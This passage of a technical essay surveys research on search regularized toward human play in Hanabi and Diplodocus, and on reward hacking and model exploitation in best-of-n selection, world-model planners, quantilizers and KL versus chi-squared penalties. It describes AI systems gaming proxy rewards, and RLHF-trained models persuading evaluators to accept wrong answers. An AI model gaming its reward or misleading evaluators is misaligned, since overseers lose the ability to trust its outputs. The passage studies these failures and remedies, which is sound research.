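Ataraxos may have fewer arbitrary conventions than older Hanabi programs, since its training included a bonus for random play. A cross-play test, pairing policies from several training runs, would settle this. It would take little compute, because each Hanabi policy took two days to train on a single graphics processor.

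### Replacing the network with an imitation of people

If the penalty preserves the habits of its reference policy, a program that plays with people needs a reference policy with human habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues tried this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They first trained a network to predict human moves, which gave them an imitation policy τ. Their method, piKL, then has each player choose the policy π that maximizes

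u(π) − λ D(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the player's expected score given what the others do, D is the KL divergence and λ is the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the solution is the same update as before, with human play in place of the program's own policy.

For chess and Go, they used an ordinary tree search like AlphaZero's, whose built-in pull toward its policy network has a similar effect. They gave it a human imitation as that network and 50 simulations per move, and measured how often its favorite move was the one a person had played:

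| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search improved the predictions, especially for strong players, presumably because strong players look ahead and an imitation network does not. In both games, the search also beat the imitation network more than 85% of the time. This is a narrow test of strength because the same network guided the search, and Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people.

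In Hanabi, they combined the penalty with SPARTA and an imitation policy trained on about 236,000 human games. The penalties are larger than in Stratego because scores run up to 25 instead of 1. The scores below are for players who always chose their top-rated action:

| Penalty λ | Human moves predicted | Score, one player searching | Score, both searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
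| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 10 | slightly above 63.6% | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

Adding a second searcher lowered the score by almost three points without a penalty but raised it with λ = 0.5. At λ = 10, the search predicted people's moves as well as the imitation did and scored about two points more, mostly by avoiding blunders that lose the whole game. These scores again come from play with a copy, so the only evidence that the program would suit human partners is its accuracy in predicting their moves.

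### Diplomacy: a strong program among strangers

Diplomacy has seven players who compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need to cooperate to make progress. In the no-press version, they can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, a player with C centers scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared center counts. The average score is one-seventh, or 14.3%.

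Equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent. With seven players this is not guaranteed, because one player may follow a different equilibrium from the others. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) illustrates the problem with DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six programs based on human data did no better than average. A single human-based program among six DORAs lost badly, so neither style was stronger overall.

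Jacob and colleagues applied piKL to this game by letting all seven simulated players adjust their policies to one another, with a penalty on each for departing from a policy trained to imitate humans. Against six copies of that imitation policy, their program scored 46.5% with no penalty and 52.7% with a penalty weight of λ = 0.001, both with a standard error of 1.7 points. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy did but scored only 21.1%. The weak penalty probably helped because it also kept the simulated opponents closer to how the actual opponents played.

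*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea during training as well as search. Its program, Diplodocus, allows for players who differ in how closely they follow the imitation. When it predicts the others' moves, it draws each player's λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move using the lowest value in that range, except on the first turn. In effect, it models the others as a mixture of careful and careless human players while playing close to its best itself.

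The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Two other programs took part: DORA and BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation policy. The researchers also ran games among a varied pool of programs:

| Program | Average score with people | Elo rank among 43 regular participants | Average score among programs |
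|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

(The ± figures are standard errors. Regular participants played at least five games.)

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to trust. As Bakhtin and colleagues point out, the tournament alone does not show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people, though Diplodocus also did better than BRBot in the games among programs. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

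DORA trained without human games, but that is probably not the only reason it did poorly. DNVI, another program in the pool, started by imitating people and then learned by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play, and it scored 15%. The programs trained without this penalty moved further from human play as training went on.

### Exploiting an imitation of a person

BRBot is trained to be the best possible partner for a network that imitates people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can go wrong in Hanabi. The imitation network learned only from situations that people got into. If its partner does something that people never do, the data doesn't determine how it should reply, but it has to reply somehow. During training, a best response tries many strange actions and keeps those that happen to work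 with the imitation network.

For example, suppose people never repeat a hint that their partner already knows. The network trained to imitate them has no examples of a repeated hint, and happens to respond to one by playing its newest card. The best response then learns to repeat hints whenever that card is playable. A person who receives such a hint will be puzzled and may start to doubt the program's other hints. Johanson and Bowling's poker best responses likewise steered games toward situations where their model had no data.

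Hu, Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting in one result. The imitation policy averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself but 23.19 with a best response to it. A more cautious program averaged only slightly more, 23.34, with a much better human model, which scored 22.66 with its own copy. The large gain with the weaker model suggests overfitting, although a skilled partner could also raise a weak player's score without overfitting.

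Their remedy has three parts:

1. **A better model of people.** They ran piKL searches at several penalties, to represent different levels of skill, and trained a new imitation on 250,000 of the resulting games.
2. **A restrained best response.** While training the program to play with this model, they added 0.1 × ln τ(a) to the value of each action a. An odd hint that people give a hundredth as often as the usual one then has to be worth 0.46 points more.
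3. **Search during the game.** Each search assumes that the partner follows the human model and stays close to the trained best response, so it mostly corrects serious mistakes.

They compared this program, piKL3, with the plain best response. In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played with both programs and with a human expert, all anonymous. A team that lost all its lives scored zero:

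| Tester | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

(The first row includes two newcomers.)

The second experiment found no clear difference between the two programs. Experts alternated between them for up to 20 games, averaging 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They had perfect scores in 32% of the games with piKL3, compared with 23% with the plain best response (p = 0.058). These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. Hu, Wu and colleagues also lacked the resources to test the three parts separately, so the better human model may account for more of the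 difference than the restraint on odd actions.

### When average human play is the wrong guide

Keeping a search close to human play can make it weaker. In the Hanabi experiments with piKL, the most human-like search scored 21.98 and the strongest 23.72. An imitation may even be weaker than the people it copies. The chess network trained on players rated about 1900 falls hundreds of Elo points short of them, so a search that stays very close to it repeats mistakes those players would not make. Diplodocus avoids some of this weakness by using a strong penalty for departing from human play for some of the players it simulates and a weak one for itself. That works only if the others can cope with a partner who plays better than they expect.

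Penalizing departures from average play also works poorly with some partners. In the first Hanabi experiment, experts scored 23.14 with one another and 19.29 with piKL3. Experts share well-known conventions, but they tend to play on sites other than the one that supplied the training games. With beginners, the human experts did worse than either program, because expert conventions are of little use to a partner who doesn't know them.

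A program that meets the same person repeatedly could adapt. Suppose 80% of people take a certain hint to mean "play this card" and 20% take it to mean "save it", and that everyone follows their own convention 90% of the time. A program fitted to the average would always assume the first meaning. But after a partner has saved the card twice, the probability that they belong to the minority is

(0.2 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 95%.

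Hu, Wu and colleagues propose a personalized penalty of this kind as future work. It would not help in a first game, and real players differ in far more than how they use one hint.

Large language models learn from human writing, which might give them shared conventions from the start. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested Hanabi teams made up of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini. When playing with copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averages 14.9 points and o4-mini averages 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these two averages, without the collapse seen in networks trained by self-play. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one pair of fairly weak players.

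Partners who know a human convention may not both apply it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game of miniature Hanabi between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 in which the team had one life, so a single misplay would end the game. GPT held a playable red 1 and a useless duplicate of the yellow 1, and an earlier hint had marked the duplicate as a 1. Gemini hinted "1" to point out the red card, reasoning that only this card was newly marked. GPT followed a common human rule that players hint only cards worth playing, concluded that both cards were playable, and chose to play the duplicate.

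Testing with enough people to measure such failures is slow and expensive. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) therefore offers stand-ins for human Hanabi players, built from a large collection of human games. The stand-ins make tests cheap and repeatable, but a program tuned to score well with them could learn to exploit their unnatural replies, as a best response does with any imitation. The paper acknowledges that validating the stand-ins will ultimately require games between programs and people.

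## The same failure with reward models and learned simulators

Ataraxos's search had the right goal, which was to win at Stratego, and the rules define a win exactly. The problem was probably the simulated opponent. Other AI systems also search against a learned model, and some have the further problem that nobody has managed to state their goal exactly.

### A wrong goal or a wrong opponent

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure without achieving what its designers intended. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a program that learned to play a racing video game and got a high score without completing the course, because its designers had rewarded something other than racing.

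Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a network that learns to grade answers from data in which longer answers are always better. It will keep giving longer answers higher grades past the length at which extra words stop helping.

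The Stratego failure is a distribution shift, since the network learned its replies and value estimates from games against itself and then met other opponents. It looks like specification gaming because the search raised its own score, q, while losing real games. (Noise may also have caused part of the collapse.)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this distinction by comparing two policies, A and B. In reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, A does better by the stated reward but B does better by the intended one. In model exploitation, the reward is correct, but A does better in a model of the world and B does better in the real world. The Stratego search exploited a model, because a player's opponent is part of the world. The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitable wrong reward, which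 helps explain why the two look so similar. Reward hacking can't always be rewritten as model exploitation.

It also proves that exploitation is very hard to rule out. If policies can vary continuously, some pair of policies will have opposite rankings in the model and the real world, unless the two rankings are identical or all policies tie in one of them. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

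The reversal may be tiny, though, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a program can plan without a large one. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. The longest horizon that guarantees no reversal larger than ε on both sides is

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate increases H only to 101 steps.

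The theorem covers only environments without hidden information, so it gives no number for Stratego. Shorter rollouts might not have helped there anyway, because they rely more on the value estimate, which assumes the same opponent.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Language models often give answers that can't be scored exactly. To score them, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model can then grade any answer. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

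Suppose a language model writes a good answer 20% of the time, an ordinary one 79.9% of the time and a misleading one 0.1% of the time. Good answers have a true quality of 1 and the others 0. The reward model scores good answers 1 and ordinary ones 0, both correctly, but gives misleading answers a 2. Best-of-n returns a good answer when it draws at least one good answer and no misleading ones, which happens with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ.

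| Answers written (n) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | under 0.01 |

The reward model's average squared error on the language model's answers is only 0.004, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test. The search finds the error because it goes through thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

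Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then used them to choose answers and graded those answers with the gold model.

As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score by

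d (α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

KL is the divergence of best-of-n from the original language model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. A larger language model benefited less from the selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

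They saw a similar rise and fall when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this experiment as its closest precedent. It notes that others have since found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

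Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because noise alone would not explain it. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, answers with higher scores are still better on average.

The same argument does not rule out noise as a cause of the failure in Stratego, because the two searches choose from different candidates. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from the language model, so if the scores were pure noise, the program would return an answer of average quality for that model. The Stratego search without its network penalty considers every legal move equally, so if its scores were pure noise, it would play at random, far below the level of its network.

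### Safer ways to choose an answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit on best-of-n. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's answers, the loss compared with a better policy is at most about

C/n + √(nε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is large if the language model rarely writes the better policy's answers. Writing more answers shrinks the first term because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but it increases the second because a badly misjudged answer is too. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow like the second term.

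Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

½ Σ π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)²,

where π₀ is the original language model and π the new policy. With a penalty of strength β, the solution is

π(a) = π₀(a) × max(0, (r(a) − λ)/β),

where r(a) is the answer's score and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an answer increases in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Under a KL penalty it increases exponentially with the score.

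The difference matters in the example with misleading answers. These are the results when each method uses about the best setting for true quality:

| Method | Good | Ordinary | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25 | 97.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.30 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.20 | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The KL penalty has to be weak enough to make good answers about 28 times as likely relative to ordinary ones. But misleading answers score twice as high as good ones, so their probability relative to ordinary answers rises by a factor of 28², or almost 800. The χ² penalty raises the probability of misleading answers only twice as much as that of good answers.

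To apply the penalty without retraining the language model, Huang and colleagues' program does the following:

1. Write n answers and score them.
2. Use the scores to estimate the cutoff λ.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
4. Return the first accepted answer.

For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as n increases. The team tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from 2024, and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the changes in accuracy compared with writing one answer were:

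| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about one point. Best-of-n did worse than a single answer only with the weakest reward model, and the χ² method had no advantage with the two largest reward models. Results on two other sets of problems were a similar mix of gains and ties. The comparison also somewhat favors the χ² method, because it uses that method's best β but fixes n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

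Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the point at which a program should stop selecting more aggressively. Their main theorem is that true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes more aggressive. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to keep improving forever.

The theorem also seems to need another condition, since quality can change direction more than once as n increases. Suppose answers are good if their scores are in the bottom 90%, or between the top 0.1% and the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 90% of the time with n = 1, 9% with n = 100, 54% with n = 1,000 and almost never with n = 100,000. Real reward models may rarely behave like this, but the possibility is a reason to test a wide range of n before deciding where quality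 peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, and calculates where true quality stops rising. It can tune n, or it can tune soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). (Here λ is a strength setting, and 1/λ plays the role of β in the Ataraxos search.)

One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n achieved around 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, small reward models were trained on preferences from a larger one and tested on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. Tuning found the peak in runs where true quality rose and then fell, but in runs where the reward model was misleading from the start, ignoring it worked best.

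HedgeTune needs true scores for tuning, just as a team building a game-playing agent needs outside opponents to choose the strength of its penalty. A developer who has only the reward model's scores cannot tell when to stop optimizing.

### Plans that work only in the simulator

A robot can plan by using a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after each action. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this kind of planning on tasks such as moving through a door between two rooms. The planner gets an image of the goal and searches for actions that bring the predicted future close to it. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

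1. Sample 300 sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence ends.
3. Keep the 30 sequences whose predicted ends are closest to the goal.
4. Sample 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeat.

After 30 rounds, the planner returns the average of its final set of sequences. The planner can keep a sequence because it is good or because the world model overestimates it. In early rounds, the planner has many bad sequences to eliminate. Later, the remaining sequences all look good, and prediction errors account for more of the differences between them.

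Tian and colleagues measured this change on a task called Wall. After 10 rounds, an average of 85% of the difference between two sequences' predicted distances from the goal carried over to the simulator that served as the real world. After 20 rounds, only 44% did.

They also executed the plan after every round on 148 Wall problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

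The effect varied a lot between tasks. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost 8% or less.

The world model's predictions were little help in telling which plans would fail. The best measure of how unusual a predicted future looked separated failed plans from successful ones only slightly better than chance, presumably because the planner had already selected futures that looked right.

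The remedy, called a round-trip check, uses real data that the planner has not searched against. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of recorded states to estimate the sum of the five actions between them. It estimates only the sum because the world models predict one state for every five actions, and the individual actions cannot be recovered from those states. During planning, the network estimates this sum for each pair of predicted states, and the planner penalizes a sequence if its actions do not add up to the estimate.

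| Task | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 76% |
| Cube (moving a block with a robot arm) | 64% | 79% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 81% |

These results are for plans carried out without replanning. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, it also did better than stopping at the best round (56%) or penalizing disagreement among five world models (61%).

The check did not end the overfitting. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. On tasks where the planner already worked well, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. It is therefore worth first executing the plans from different rounds to see whether a planner needs the check.

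Most of the trouble on Wall came from an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The planner exploited this mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and retraining the world model raised success to 82% without any check.

Replanning also helps, because the robot observes its actual position before planning again. With a second plan and only ten rounds per search, the planner alone solved 88% of the Wall problems, and the check made almost no difference. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. Ataraxos also replans on every turn, but it can't recover a piece lost to a failed bluff in Stratego.

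*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a similar failure with a different planner. The planner's plan after four updates completed a block-pushing task, but its plan after twelve updates failed despite a better predicted score. This happened in only one scene, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the world model on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories, so that the model learns from the situations planning produces. Developers of reward models can similarly collect new human judgments as the language model changes. KataGo's developers tried this kind of repair in Go, but new attackers kept finding other weaknesses.

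Another approach is to search near a policy that already works. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans around the action chosen by a robot's usual policy. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it.

### How much protection comes from a trusted policy

The most direct argument for staying close to a trusted policy comes from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains the motivation in *New paper* (2015) with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nobody told it to avoid one.

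A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by their scores, then picks at random from the top fraction of that policy's probability. With a fraction of 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as before. If π₀ is the trusted policy, π the quantilizer and c(a) the harm an action causes, then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ 10 Σ π₀(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted policy, however wrong the scores are. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under such a limit when nothing else is known about the harm.

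In the three-move Stratego example, a quantilizer that uses the top half of the network's probability plays the good move A 98% of the time and the bad bluff C 2%. This policy is worth 0.092 against other opponents, compared with 0.090 for the network and 0.080 for the KL-penalized search. The KL penalty let the probability of C quadruple, while the quantilizer could only double it. If the quantilizer used only the top 10%, it would play C 10% of the time and be worth 0.060.

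The guarantee requires that harm is never negative and that the trusted policy rarely causes any. Ten times a small risk of disaster may still be too much. The factor can also multiply across decisions, so a program that uses a 10% quantilizer separately for each of three decisions can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely. Best-of-n can similarly make an answer at most n times as likely, which offers little protection when n is in the thousands.

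Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty has no comparable guarantee. They treat a score as true usefulness plus an error, and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving an answer whose score of 1,000 is entirely error. A new policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, and its KL divergence from the trusted policy is only about 0.15. Suppose another such answer scores a million and has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. Giving it once in 100,000 times also adds 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. The policy becomes no more useful, but its score can increase without limit while the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure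 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If instead the probability of a score t fell like e⁻ᵗ, adding 10 points in this way would always require a divergence of about 10. They prove that if such light-tailed errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy as useful as one likes. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent.

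They examined two reward models by scoring 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 answers from a language model, and by searching for text with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it. A cap on the score rules out the unlimited case, and Stratego values already lie between −1 and +1. Errors can still do harm under a cap, since the KL penalty did poorly in the example with misleading answers even though no score exceeded 2.

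The χ² penalty handles the extreme example much better. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the divergence is about 50,000 for the answer that scores 1,000 and 50 million for the one that scores a million. In general, if the original scores have a finite variance, a policy cannot greatly raise its average score while its χ² divergence stays small.

The trusted policy is often a network that imitates people, because nobody can write down exactly what a careful person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Michael Cohen and colleagues, considers an ideal imitator that assigns probabilities to different theories of how a person behaves. In a new situation, the imitator may give some probability to an action that the person would never take.

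If a learned model of a person gives a 1% probability to an action the person would never take, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, from the model. Its divergence from the person's real policy would be infinite. The Hanabi network in the previous section had a similar problem because it had to respond to a repeated hint, but its training data had no examples of people repeating one.

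Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator instead. With high confidence, it gives an action no more probability than the person would. It asks for help when it is unsure. They sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". One drawback is that people may have to keep answering requests for help. Another is that in some situations there may be no policy that stays close to such a cautious imitator.

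A penalty on single actions can also miss the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a trusted policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 60% of the time. The divergence at each step is only 0.02. But after 400 steps, the new policy has typically stepped right about 240 times, and the trusted policy would take at least that many steps to the right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

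*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, uses the χ² divergence to penalize a policy for visiting states more or less often than a trusted policy does. The paper proves that if the score and the true reward have a correlation r across the trusted policy's states and actions, the penalized score gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength is the standard deviation of the score times √(1 − r²). The second factor is 0.14 at r = 0.99 and 0.87 at r = 0.5, so a less reliable score requires a stronger penalty.

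Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing visited states led to higher true reward than penalizing actions in every environment they tested. In some environments, they struggled to tune an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement. But their method has to estimate how often policies visit each state, and the right penalty strength depends on a correlation that is hard to measure when the true reward is unknown.

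Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to visited states, but their theorems do not cover the χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend.

In Stratego, the penalty applies to one move at a time, so hundreds of small changes could in principle lead the game into positions that self-play rarely reached. The penalized search was still stronger than the network alone, which suggests any harm from this was smaller than the benefit of searching.

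### When nobody can check the result

A Stratego team can play other opponents to find out whether its search has overfitted. The games may be slow, but every result correctly measures the goal. The rules also define the best replies, so a program can improve its simulated opponent with more computation, as poker solvers do.

In some uses of language models, the output can also be checked. A program can run tests on code or check a formal proof. Huang and colleagues could measure the damage from best-of-n because their problems had known answers, and Tian and colleagues could execute every plan in a simulator.

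No rules define the best answer to an open-ended request, such as one for advice, and more computation does not reveal what the person would want after careful thought. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the standard of quality, so their results do not measure how its scores differ from what people want. Two reward models trained on similar data may also share mistakes, in which case checking one against the other is a weaker test than playing Stratego against an unrelated opponent.

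Human evaluators can be misled too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made language models more persuasive, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. A larger panel of evaluators would help only if some of them could check the answers independently.
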